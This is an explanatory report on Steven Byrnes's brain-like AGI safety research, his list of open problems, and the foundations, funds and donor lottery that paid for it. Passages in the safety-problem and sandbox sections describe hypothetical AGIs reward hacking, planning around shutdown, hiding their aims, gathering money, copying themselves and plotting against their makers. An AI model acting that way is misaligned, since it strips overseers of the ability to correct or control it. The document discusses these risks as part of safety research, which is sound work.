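# Uptake and funding of research on the safety of brain-like AGI

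## What brain-like AGI safety research is, and who pays for AI safety research

Brain-like AGI safety is the study of how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if it learns and makes decisions by principles similar to those of the human brain. No such system exists yet. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, wrote most of the literature. His 15-part series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), sets out the subject and ends with a list of open problems. He has kept revising it since. Yearly surveys of AI safety have counted between one and five people working on the topic.

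Research on the safety of brain-like AGI earns no revenue and concerns a machine that nobody can test. It therefore needs funders, and whether they pay for it depends a good deal on whether they find Byrnes's argument convincing. That argument starts with neuroscience, adds one small piece of mathematics, and ends with a problem that Byrnes does not know how to solve.

### What counts as AGI, and as brain-like

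Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of the series, he describes an algorithm that can figure things out, understand what is going on and get things done, which most adults and whole societies can do but toddlers and chimpanzees can't. It need not be able to solve every problem, but when stuck it might build a tool or find a workaround. When he revised the series in January 2026, he offered a concrete test, which he repeated in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026). The system would have to write a business plan, found the company and grow it over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human stepping in. He judged that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind today's leading AI systems, fell far short of that, however well they did on exam questions. Many people in AI use the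 term for something less demanding, so people can disagree about whether AGI is near even when they agree about what current systems can do.

Brain-like AGI, in Byrnes's sense, is AGI that works for the same underlying reasons that people are intelligent. Its builders could reverse-engineer the brain or arrive at the same techniques independently; both count. They need not copy every part of the brain. People born without a cerebellum can hold down jobs, so builders could presumably leave it out, and they need not simulate individual neurons either. Whole brain emulation, by contrast, would copy an entire brain into software. Byrnes compares predicting AGI to predicting the future of flight in 1870. "Kinda like birds" would have been a reasonable guess, and the Wright brothers did learn from large soaring birds, but they left out the flapping and took propellers from airships. He puts the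 chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his series to matter at well over 50 per cent, but adds that nobody really knows.

He expects brain-like AGI to arrive, though he isn't enthusiastic about it, and he wants people to be ready. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety.

Byrnes classes the brain as a model-based reinforcement learner. A reinforcement learner tries things, receives a numerical score for how good or bad the result was, and does more of what scored well. A model-based one also learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan. For example, a person who dislikes being cold can decide against jumping into a lake without first trying it. Existing programs of this kind have mastered board games and Atari games. According to Byrnes, the brain runs a more powerful variety that nobody has yet invented in code.

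### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through experience, like those of a neural network that starts from random numbers. He puts more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume in this category, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and calls it the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. Genes largely fix its circuits in advance. It runs reflexes such as vomiting and sends the Learning Subsystem the signals, most importantly reward, that determine the purpose of its learning.

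One of his arguments for the split concerns mice, which flee from a dark shape expanding overhead because it often means a bird of prey. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise that shape, but which neurons will store it is not determined in advance, so the genome cannot connect them to the circuit for running away. An innate reaction therefore needs a separate visual system that does not depend on learning, and the brainstem has one, the superior colliculus. Taste and smell also have duplicate pathways.

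Byrnes holds that the same subsystem contains the social instincts, the innate reactions that give rise to compassion, friendship, spite and the wish for approval. The term refers to circuitry rather than ideas, so a person can understand fairness well and feel no pull towards it. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do science and run companies while caring about other people in a very different way from most. If he is right about them, general intelligence does not by itself produce kindness. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting. Byrnes expects the same of humans, which is a plausible extrapolation.

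It is hard to say how many neuroscientists accept all this. Byrnes says that researchers in the older "connectionist" tradition would probably agree that the cortex learns from scratch, but that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably object strongly because they think evolution built specialised modules into it. At least one researcher has praised Byrnes's work outside AI safety's own forums. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, this researcher, who had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals, calls it a remarkable synthesis. Much of the safety argument would hold even if some of the neuroscience is wrong, because any AGI that learns by reinforcement needs a source of reward.

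### Why the reward function is a separate choice

The reward function is the rule that tells a reinforcement learner how good or bad what just happened was. To see why it stands apart from the rest of the design, it helps to look at the textbook formula for the learner's error signal, the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the agent's previous situation and s′ is the one it has just reached. V(s) is the agent's current estimate of future reward from s, V(s′) is the same estimate for s′, and r is the reward received in between. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The result, δ (delta), measures surprise, and is positive if things went better than estimated and negative if they went worse. After each step, the agent shifts V(s) in the direction of δ. In an "actor-critic" learner, the type to which Byrnes compares the brain, δ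 also makes the agent more likely to repeat an action that led to a positive surprise.

A hypothetical agent manages a small shop. Each morning it can either sell things at the counter, which brings in $1,000, or take out a $5,000 loan at the bank. Then the day ends. One copy of the agent gets a reward equal to the rise in the bank balance, in thousands, and another copy gets a reward equal to the rise in the balance minus debts. In both copies, γ is 0.9, every V starts at zero, and each correction moves V by half of δ.

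For the first copy, the first loan gives δ = 5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 5, so V(bank) rises to 2.5. The second gives δ = 5 + 0 − 2.5 = 2.5, so V(bank) rises to 3.75. With more visits, V(bank) approaches 5 and V(counter) approaches 1. Walking to the bank gives no immediate reward, but it leads to a place worth 5, so the value of the morning settles at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the agent then tries the counter instead, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 4.5 = −3.6. This is much worse than it expected, so it learns not to do that again. For the second copy, a loan is worth nothing because the debt cancels the cash. The value of its mornings settles at 0.9, and a trip to the bank gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

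| | Reward: rise in balance | Reward: rise in balance minus debts |
|---|---|---|
| r for a loan | 5 | 0 |
| r for a day's sales | 1 | 1 |
| V(bank) after learning | 5 | 0 |
| V(counter) after learning | 1 | 1 |
| What the agent comes to want | Loans | Sales |

The learning rule and the world are the same in both columns, and the two agents could even have learned exactly the same facts about loans. Their goals differ because somebody wrote a different line of code for r. If r is always zero, every V and δ stays at zero too. Byrnes makes this point about MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, in his January 2026 revision. With its reward fixed at zero, MuZero would keep making random moves forever and would not start to pursue justice.

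His model of the brain has more parts than this formula. For example, *Big picture of motivation*, the sixth post of the series, draws on circuits that learn to predict a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. But the division of labour is the same. Evolution supplied the rule for r in people, and programmers will supply it in a brain-like AGI.

### The safety problem

The agent that favors loans followed the objective its programmer wrote, which differed slightly from the profitable shop the programmer wanted. *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), illustrates this problem with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well in a way its designers never intended.

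Today, when an agent misbehaves, programmers can easily switch it off, change the reward function and try again. Byrnes thinks this loop explains why reinforcement learning research is going so well, and he expects it to fail eventually. A sufficiently good planner will plan around the prospect of shutdown, much as a person who suspects the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its aims, gather money and copy itself to other computers. Those steps are useful for almost any long-term goal, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. So demonstrations and profits could keep improving for years, right up until programmers can no longer correct the agent this way.

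Byrnes does not think this outcome is inevitable. The danger comes from an AGI caring about how the world will be weeks or years from now. People care about that too, but they also care about things like keeping a promise today, and they have still developed science and a global economy. An AGI with a similar mix of motives might be both capable and tolerable to live with. No one knows which reward function would produce one, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) Byrnes complains that the people working hardest on AGI through reinforcement learning are not giving the question much thought.

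Reward hacking is well known in small systems. Extrapolating from there to an AGI that deceives its makers relies on reasoning about how capable planners behave, and no brain-like AGI exists on which to check that reasoning. One can find it plausible, since it is hard to say exactly where it would fail, and still be unsure how much to rely on it.

### Two types of plan

Byrnes uses the term "technical alignment problem" for the task of giving an AGI the motivations its designers intended. Since at least 2022 he has had two general ideas for solving it, which he calls "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI" in *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of the series.

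Under the first plan, the programmers decide what the AGI should want and instill that desire as directly as they can. The desire might be to obey its supervisor, follow the law or design a better solar cell. Their tools would include the reward function and techniques for finding and adjusting concepts inside the trained system.

Under the second plan, researchers work out how human social instincts operate, leave out the ones nobody would want in a machine, such as the lust for power, and build the rest into the reward function. The AGI then develops its own desires, as a child does, instead of having them chosen for it. The plan is attractive because some humans turn out wise and kind, so a reward function that allows for kindness must be possible; *Reward Function Design* (2025) calls the instincts an existence proof. The first plan has no comparable example in nature.

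Much of the second plan relies on two mechanisms that Byrnes believes he has identified. The first, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. The second, Approval Reward, works the same way when the friend's feelings are about them, and he thinks it grows into pride and a concern for being a decent person. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) explains that he wants both because an AGI with sympathy alone might decide that the kindest thing to do with people is to strap them to tables and put them on heroin drips.

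Byrnes thinks programmers can't skip the neuroscience and just raise an AGI in a loving family. People have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees that way, and some of those attempts ended with torn-off limbs. Upbringing works on children because they are born with instincts that respond to it.

In *My AGI safety research*, his December 2025 review of the year, Byrnes wrote that both plans have severe problems that may or may not have solutions, and that he had no better ideas. His main worry about planting desires is that an AGI keeps learning. The meaning of a desire to follow the law is fairly clear when programmers install it, but much less clear after the AGI has invented things that no law mentions. He also found it unnerving that such an AGI would have a motivation system unlike that of any creature that has ever lived.

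His fear about social instincts was different. They might produce good behaviour only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives among humans and has roughly as much power as they do, and those conditions might have to hold for as long as the agent runs, not just during training. He doubted that anyone could arrange that for an AGI. Each plan also struck him as a "hacky mess". He had come to see the two plans as points on one spectrum, and he didn't much like any part of it.

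By July 2026 Byrnes's view had changed slightly. The *Notes* describe him as much more pessimistic about planting desires, and discuss at length whether honesty would survive a huge imbalance of power. Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, which a superintelligence might have no reason to do. He concluded that a motive rooted in pride at being honest could still hold up, but only if the designers set it up in the right way, and he has only a sketch of how. This makes him an unusual grantee. Four years in, the programme's leading researcher expects his favourite plan to fail and recommends it because the others look worse. A funder could take that as a reason to stop paying or to pay for more people, and the technical work doesn't settle which.

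### How this differs from prosaic alignment

Most technical safety research is prosaic alignment, which aims to make AI safe on the assumption that AGI will come from methods like today's. Since it became dominant after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, it has in practice meant work on LLMs: training them to follow instructions, testing them, monitoring them and studying their internals. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI safety overlaps hardly at all with the safety of LLM-like AGI, but a good deal with the safety of actor-critic reinforcement learners. He argues that LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating what people wrote, and pick up much ordinary human behaviour along the way. An agent that chooses actions for the reward they bring doesn't acquire human behaviour this way, so success at making an LLM follow common-sense instructions tells us little about how to manage a brain-like AGI.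 The contrast would weaken if reinforcement learning came to supply most of what LLMs can do. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes still placed LLMs mostly outside the class of systems that frightens him.

### Who pays

In his 2025 review, Byrnes gives two reasons to fund research on brain-like AGI safety even though LLMs are already here. The blunt one is his guess that LLMs will stall before they reach AGI. The one he calls diplomatic is that nobody yet knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use, so safety researchers should spread their work across the plausible kinds, and the brain-like kind has far fewer resources. A funder who gives brain-like AGI a one in ten chance could accept this second reason. The money pays for a literature that future developers can consult when, as Byrnes imagines, they reach the "reward function" slot in their code and realise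 they don't know what to put there.

The work is cheap by the standards of AI because it needs no large experiments, only a salary, time and access to neuroscience papers. In principle, quite different kinds of funders could therefore support it.

Foundations give away money from one or a few rich donors, and their staff usually choose the grants. A foundation can afford to pay a researcher for years. Some publish calls for proposals that describe the research they want, which helps applicants whose work fits. The largest foundation in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Foundations can also employ researchers themselves. The Astera Institute in California, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has supported Byrnes since August 2022.

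Small-grant funds pool donations from many people and have a few knowledgeable volunteers or part-time staff distribute them. The grants often go to individuals and often last a year or less. The main example here is the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for projects on catastrophic risk. Such funds suit researchers with unusual ideas and no institution, but they work less well for a ten-year research programme because the researcher has to keep reapplying.

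In a donor lottery, donors put money into a pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide alone where all of it goes, with odds in proportion to what each put in. Someone who contributes $5,000 to a pot totalling $100,000 has a 5 per cent chance of directing the full amount. On average that donor directs $5,000, the same as by giving alone, but only the winner has to spend weeks looking for a good use of the money, and the sum is large enough to justify the effort. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, ran the lottery that helped to pay for the first version of the series. The Centre and Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, appear together in the series' acknowledgements.

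Governments fund AI safety research through their science agencies and, since 2023, through dedicated bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They usually award the money to universities and other organisations through formal competitions, where an independent researcher who publishes in blog posts is at a disadvantage.

AI companies also employ their own safety teams. These teams can offer high salaries and access to the most capable models, and they study the systems their employers build and sell, which at the leading companies are LLMs. Byrnes doubts that commercial pressure would lead even a company that built brain-like AGI to do the most important kind of alignment research, because he thinks a profit-seeking firm will never have an immediate economic need for it.

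## The 2022 list of open problems and its appeal to funders

Byrnes ended *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* with a list of research he wanted others to take up, written partly with funders in mind. In May 2022 it had seven entries, each rated out of five stars for how keen he was on it. In the January 2026 revision he added an eighth, the design of reward functions, as he explains in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. By then he had also lowered the rating for checking his own neuroscience from four stars to three.

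He sorts the entries by how they would look to an outsider. Some look like normal neuroscience, some look like normal computer science, and the rest make no sense without mentioning AGI. He did this for readers whose boss, funder or tenure committee thinks AGI safety is stupid, and who may want to avoid the last group. He says little about who should do most of the work, but the skills needed are easy enough to guess.

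| Problem | What it looks like | Likely workers | Stars in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the series' neuroscience | Neuroscience | Neuroscientists | 3 (4 in 2022) |
| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | Neuroscience | Theorists, experimental labs | 5 |
| Build a huge world-model that people can read | Computer science | Machine-learning engineers | 3 |
| Build a secure sandbox for AGIs | Computer science | Security engineers | 3 |
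| Design reward functions | Computer science | Reinforcement learning researchers | 4 (new in 2026) |
| Handle the edge cases of concepts | AGI safety | Alignment researchers | 5 |
| Prove things about learned world-models | AGI safety | Mathematicians | 5 |
| Solve the whole problem | AGI safety | Generalists | 5 |

All three of the problems that involve talking openly about AGI have five stars, but only one of the other five problems does, so researchers who need to be discreet must pass up most of the top-rated work. Byrnes would also give reward function design five stars if the researcher aimed it narrowly at alignment, but a sceptical boss would notice that focus.

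### The neuroscience

Byrnes named the first entry the "Is Steve full of crap when he talks about neuroscience?" research programme. Six posts in the series make bold claims about how the brain works, and as far as he knew, nobody had carefully analysed whether they are true. Someone who knows the literature could do so. Byrnes would be delighted to learn that neuroscientists had settled the matter long ago. If the claims turned out to be false, he thinks readers should throw out the rest of the series too.

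This looks like the natural project to fund first, since a good review needs no laboratory and much of the list depends on the answer. The lower rating makes sense if Byrnes has grown more confident, but a funder who doesn't share his confidence should probably rate the project higher than he does. Even his starting point is contested. When a reader asked why neuroscientists believe the brain runs on reinforcement learning, he replied that they don't all believe it, and that much depends on the definition. The brain qualifies if the term covers anything that tends to repeat what worked, but not if it covers only the algorithms that AI researchers now call reinforcement learning.

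The second entry, on social instincts, has had five stars from the start. Byrnes asks researchers to find the circuits in the Steering Subsystem that produce innate social reactions, identify each circuit's inputs and outputs, and explain how those reactions develop into moral behaviour over a lifetime of learning. He thinks neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none on how it determines what to reward. Researchers can study learning without knowing much about the reward function, because an experiment needs only one reliable reward and one reliable punishment, such as cheese and electric shocks for rats.

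The "compassion / spite circuit" that Byrnes proposed in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* illustrates what would count as a result. The brainstem and hypothalamus need some way to detect that a feeling belongs to somebody else. Byrnes suggests that when a person thinks of another human, an innate signal briefly turns their attention away from their own bodily sensations. Any feeling the cortex signals at that moment is probably a guess about the other person, so the circuit can respond to it with compassion for a friend or spite for an enemy. The thirteenth post of the series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, gives the example of schadenfreude at a rival's suffering. Byrnes calls the circuit putative, and he wants connectomic data (maps of which neurons connect to which) to test ideas like it.

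In 2022 a reader asked him how to reverse-engineer these instincts. He answered "I don't know!" and suggested armchair theorising, weighing existing theories, going through existing data and running new experiments. Academic groups are best placed to do the experiments. He has no doctorate in neuroscience and hoped that the rest didn't require one.

Even if the research succeeded completely and showed how to build simple sympathy into a toy model, researchers might still have no idea how an AGI with that sympathy would handle a moral dilemma no human has faced. Byrnes has a related worry about power and speed that the circuit diagrams alone wouldn't resolve.

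### The computer science

A world-model is an agent's learned picture of how things work. Byrnes expects an AGI's world-model to contain terabytes of unlabelled entries, including concepts that no human has thought of. An enormous, openly available world-model written in terms people understand could help them make sense of the AGI's model. He once proposed buying Cyc, a decades-old project that encodes common-sense knowledge by hand, but he would be just as happy if machine learning did the job better and more cheaply, since the goal is the finished resource. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that AGI programmers would ignore it or find it little more useful than a mediocre one, and he gives the project three stars.

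The sandbox would be a secure computing environment for an AGI at the start of its training. Because such a system learns its desires from scratch, Byrnes expects it to act erratically at best and plan against its makers at worst, so it needs somewhere to learn without internet access. The goal is a sandbox that is both very secure and easy to use. Byrnes gave the project three stars mostly because he doesn't know the subject well and didn't want to be its champion, so the rating is a weak indication of the project's value.

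Both projects could also appeal to funders who hold no particular beliefs about brains. Researchers who want mathematical guarantees about AI systems also want readable world-models, and people in "AI control", who look for ways to use AI safely even if it is working against them, want sandboxes.

Of the problems on the list, Byrnes has recently promoted reward function design most actively. He made the case for it in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, which began as a five-minute talk. The reward function shapes what an agent comes to want, yet Byrnes thinks a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance among neuroscientists who work on AI. They study the cortex and basal ganglia, but almost none of them study the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates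 the reward function.

He gives one hint of why the problem is hard. The code can only punish the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, even though the first sounds like a good idea and the second like a bad one.

Programmers also can't write down what the AGI should want and use that as the reward. In a discussion under *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes pointed out that the agent might still learn to want something else. Anyone who could express the right motivation perfectly in code wouldn't need a reward function, because they could delete the reinforcement learning and give the motivation directly to the part of the system that makes plans.

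Few ideas for reward functions exist so far, including curiosity drives, which reward an agent for exploring; reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps; and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Byrnes wants dozens more. Above all, he wants a reward function that leads an AGI to care about human welfare for its own sake, though he would also like to know if no such function exists. He had read analyses of the problem by Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, and David Silver with Richard Sutton, all of whom are pursuing AGI of this general kind. He judged these analyses cursory and flawed, but gave their writers credit because most researchers don't offer one at all.

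Engineers working on more immediate problems have found something similar. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes experts designing reward functions by ad hoc trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. These papers are part of a small literature on reward design, but they examine whether a reward function matches a known task such as driving, and one that passed all eight checks could still be of no use in working out how to make an AGI kind.

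One reader of Byrnes's appeal replied that work on LLMs has the same gap. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning, but alignment researchers mostly study the few reward schemes already in use instead of trying different ones. If that is right, this entry could attract funders who expect AGI to come from LLMs, and those funders have most of the money.

### The problems that are openly about AGI

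The first of these problems arises for anyone who tries to plant a desire in an AGI directly. Programmers might show it labelled examples until it learns the concept "helpful", and arrange for that concept to feel good. Byrnes thinks this could be a decent beginning, but a concept is a web of associations, and in strange cases some of them fit while others don't. Deconverting a religious fundamentalist who believes in a false god, for example, is helpful in some senses of the word and not in others. The AGI would need a principled way to refine its concepts in such cases so that people would approve of the outcome, and Byrnes has no great ideas for one. In 2022 he suggested that interested readers apply for a job at AlignedAI, whose co-founder Stuart Armstrong had coined the term "concept extrapolation" for this problem. By 2026 Byrnes no longer knew whether the company was still working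 on it.

Byrnes next asks for a proof of "anything whatsoever" about what the entries in a learned world-model mean. An AGI's desires would refer to those entries, so a theorem about their meaning would let people know for certain what the system was trying to do. He doesn't know how to prove one and concedes that the problem may be intractable. He sees related work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and among people who study "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds tend to settle on the same concepts. He isn't convinced that any of it is a complete route to alignment.

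"Solving the whole problem" is a catch-all for fitting the pieces together and noticing what is missing, such as a good plan for training environments or a protocol for sandbox tests. Byrnes can't split the work into separate projects because so many design choices affect each other. That makes it awkward to fund in the usual way. Nobody can specify the finished product, so a funder more or less has to choose a person and trust them.

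### Should researchers tailor their work to conventional funders?

Byrnes strongly advises against choosing projects that have to both help with AGI safety and impress a funder, such as a government science agency. He tried this early on, and although people had warned him that it would go badly, he says he still dramatically underestimated how badly. He ended up blogging about AGI safety in the little time left over from a full-time job and two young children, and he thinks this did far more good than full days on his best compromise project would have done. He gives the same warning about pleasing a thesis committee, a boss or a future hiring panel. His essay on the subject, *Changing the world through slack & hobbies*, recommends a job that leaves time, energy and freedom to explore, an option that it says people who want to do good seldom discuss.

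An example with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose a researcher with an unrelated job spends 8 good spare hours a week on safety. A conventional grant would pay for 40 hours a week, but only part of the work on a tailored project would be useful. If the researcher could still spend the 8 spare hours on safety, they couldn't lose by taking the grant. If the project used up those hours, the grant would be worth taking only if more than 8 of the 40 paid hours, or 20 per cent, were useful.

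Byrnes's experience suggests that an interesting project at work uses up a person's idle thoughts. When his day job involved lidar, which measures distance with lasers, he caught himself thinking about it in the shower, and his hobby of AGI safety research slowed down. He was never very excited by military navigation algorithms, and while working on those he thought about AGI in his spare moments and made faster progress.

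A tailored project has to be more useful to be worth taking if a funder who cares about safety might say yes. If a researcher who holds out has a one in four chance of winning 40 fully useful hours, and otherwise gets 8, holding out is worth 16 hours on average. The tailored project then has to be more than 40 per cent useful to beat it. A researcher therefore loses most by compromising when the overlap is small and funding from someone who cares about safety is within reach. Both seem to have been true of Byrnes. But he is one person describing a career that worked out, and we hear less from people who held out for such funding and never got any.

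His argument is weakest for experiments. Nobody can map a region of the hypothalamus at home in their spare time. A laboratory that wanted to do so could honestly describe the work to an ordinary neuroscience funder, because nearly all of it would be useful for both neuroscience and AGI safety.

He is probably right about the more theoretical entries. The US National Science Foundation, which supports basic research at American universities, announced $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024. Of this, $5 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The foundation asked for systems that hold up under unprecedented conditions, better monitoring, and ways to inspect what a trained model is doing internally. Someone building a sandbox might have fitted in easily, but a researcher hoping to prove theorems about the desires of a hypothetical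 machine would have had to propose something else, and could have applied only through an American university or non-profit.

### What he asked for and what followed

Byrnes hoped that somebody would turn at least a few of the entries into specific, funded requests for proposals, and he offered to help anyone who emailed him. In the thirteenth post, he had made a similar offer to laboratories that could make progress on social instincts but lacked the money. When he announced the finished series in 2022, he said he would be delighted to discuss the list with researchers, funders and people who thought it was stupid.

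Readers mostly liked the list. One called for the work on social instincts to be funded, and another agreed. The moderators of LessWrong, a forum that published the series, chose the final post for their curated selection, although they normally choose a series' opening post. An early reader of the series, who had found past progress underwhelming, was less enthusiastic but thought a growing field could take a chance on brain-based methods.

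The list also attracted a few volunteers. Gunnar Zarncke and a collaborator were compiling candidate instincts, and their small team had started to simulate instinct-driven learning in a toy world. They wanted to know how to apply for funding. They needed only to rent graphics chips at about a dollar an hour, which might come to more than $1,000 a month. A grant to simulate social instincts followed.

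No funder appears to have issued a request for proposals built around any problem on the list, though Byrnes repeated his offer in January 2026 in almost the same words, with "eight" in place of "seven". The large foundations wrote their own requests instead. Longview Philanthropy has put out a request for work on digital minds, so being speculative doesn't alone explain why Byrnes's problems were passed over. The list itself may be part of the reason. A request for proposals works best when the funder can describe a finished project, and Byrnes says of two of his five-star problems that he has no great ideas or doesn't know how to start.

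### How much money there is

In 2022 Byrnes thought that technical AGI safety received perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, all of it from foundations as far as he knew. He told readers that salaries were becoming competitive with the private sector. In the 2026 revision he warns them not to expect parity. He also cites a larger funding total of about $150 million a year worldwide, based on data through 2024, which includes the companies' safety teams and some government money. He writes that almost all of it goes to LLMs and governance. Technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs probably gets "well under 1%", which would be less than $1.5 million.

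The total probably comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which counts $111.2 million in grants for 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million of that, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $13.2 million. The overview also estimates that four AI companies spend about $32 million a year on safety, which brings the total to roughly $143 million.

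The company figure is uncertain. The author guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover overheads, which gave a range of $19 million to $54 million. The guesses date from when Anthropic had 164 employees. Academic work outside the big safety funds is even harder to count, with estimates running from $220,000 to $64 million. The whole tally is also old now. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving made a single grant of $22.7 million, about 15 per cent of Byrnes's annual total, to Epoch AI, a research group whose earlier grants the overview had counted as safety funding.

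Byrnes warns that any such number depends on what the person counting considers real safety research. The overview covers work on reducing risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and jobs. He says some people would count everything Anthropic spends, which he puts at $5 billion a year and rising. $1.5 million is about 0.03 per cent of that. Others would be outraged by this definition, because they think only a few scattered researchers are making real progress and the companies are making things worse. By their count, the work outside LLMs might be a large share of a very small field.

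Byrnes's "well under 1%" is a guess, and headcounts only partly support it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. One per cent of 1,100 is 11 people. The one to five people who work on brain-like AGI are well below that, but Byrnes's category includes everyone who does technical alignment research without LLMs, including some of the theorists on his own list. Eleven seems too few to cover them all, so his estimate may be somewhat low. He considers the subfield small but not saturated, and thinks that people with good ideas have a decent chance of finding funding.

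## The grants that paid for the work, 2021 to 2026

Four payments for work on brain-like AGI safety are publicly known. Byrnes received two, his colleague Seth Herd received one, and the fourth went to Gunnar Zarncke, the software engineer whose small team had begun to simulate instincts in a toy world. Only the amount of Zarncke's payment is known, and it is small.

| Start | Recipient | Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
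|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Byrnes | Beth Barnes, through a donor lottery | Not public | A year of full-time research |
| August 2022 | Byrnes | Astera Institute | Not public | A job, with research of his choosing |
| October 2022 | Zarncke | Long-Term Future Fund | $16,600 | Simulating socially driven learning |
| About 2023 | Herd | Astera Institute | Not public | Full-time alignment research, now mostly on LLMs |

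### The lottery winner

From 2015 until early 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at Draper, a non-profit research lab in the Boston area. According to his account on LessWrong, he left when a sponsor gave him "out of the blue" enough money to work on AGI safety full time for a year. He thanked Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery. He planned to immerse himself in the latest thinking about what algorithm the brain runs and apply it to AGI safety. He also hoped to get neuroscientists talking about what would happen if they succeeded.

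The money almost certainly came from a donor lottery drawn on 31 January 2020. Deere (2019) reported in an update to *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* that Elizabeth Barnes had won the right to direct $500,000. Byrnes got his grant more than a year later and shared the money with other grantees. One of them welcomed him to the "small family of people funded by Beth" and remarked on how varied their research was. Neither the size of his grant nor the way Barnes divided the money seems to be public, but he got less than $500,000, and probably much less.

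The grant also seems to have lasted more than a year. Byrnes joined Astera 17 months after he started, and in the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* he thanks Barnes and the lottery for funding "in 2021-2022". Barnes may have extended the grant, or Byrnes may have stretched the money. Either way, it paid for the series, which he started in late 2021 as the background section of a technical post. The series took up nearly all his working time until May 2022.

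In these lotteries the organisers fix the pot in advance, and a guarantor covers whatever the donors don't put in. Suppose donors contribute $300,000 of a $500,000 pot. A donor who put in $10,000 has a 2 per cent chance of winning, so if finding a good recipient takes 100 hours, that donor can expect to spend only 2 hours on the search. The chance that no donor wins is 40 per cent. No donor won a $100,000 pot in the 2018–19 round, and the organisers kept the money to guarantee later lotteries.

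The winner of a donor lottery can also pay for things that small donors can't, which EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* gives as one of the two main reasons to enter. This matters a lot for research like Byrnes's, since few people with a family would leave a steady job for $10,000.

A lottery helps unusual projects because one person, the winner, decides where the money goes. If the donors behind 5 per cent of a full $500,000 pot wanted to fund brain-like AGI safety and the rest thought it a waste, separate giving would provide $25,000 for the topic, which is too little for a year's salary. A committee that decided by majority vote would give it nothing. A lottery would also provide $25,000 on average, but with a 1 in 20 chance that a sympathetic donor wins and can support a researcher for several years.

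The winner's freedom was limited because the Centre legally controlled the money, and Deere warned that the Centre was likely to be wary of riskier grants. American and British winners could avoid this by using a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that pays out on the donor's advice. Barnes's choice of route isn't public.

Deere and Vollmer (2020), in *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, argue that winners will choose better because they have reason to think for longer. A commenter replied that one winner will probably support fewer projects than many separate donors would. That is a fair objection to lotteries in general, but it matters little here because separate donors would probably not have paid Byrnes a salary at all. The bigger drawback for a research programme is that the next winner may have completely different interests. Later pots reached $2 million,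 according to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, and no later winner is known to have spent any of the money on brain-like AGI safety.

### The post at Astera

Jed McCaleb offered Byrnes a place at Astera in 2022. Byrnes said in *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1* that he lives near Boston and works remotely for the foundation, which is in Berkeley. He is a research fellow there, but his salary, the length of his contract and any conditions attached to it are not public. Astera's page about him, *Steve Byrnes*, is two sentences long and takes most of its wording from his own website.

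He seems to have had almost complete freedom to choose what he worked on, which a grantee who had promised specific results could hardly have had. In 2024 he wrote eight posts about how people picture their own minds, including posts on multiple personality disorder, spiritual awakening and hearing voices. They grew out of one of the leads he was following on social instincts. Early in 2025 he spent a week on heritability because he had read a book about it over the winter break. He had paused his main neuroscience project at the end of 2024 to work on alignment directly, and in the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research* he compared the new work to wading through waist-deep mud. He ends both reviews by inviting anyone who thinks he should spend his time differently to make their case.

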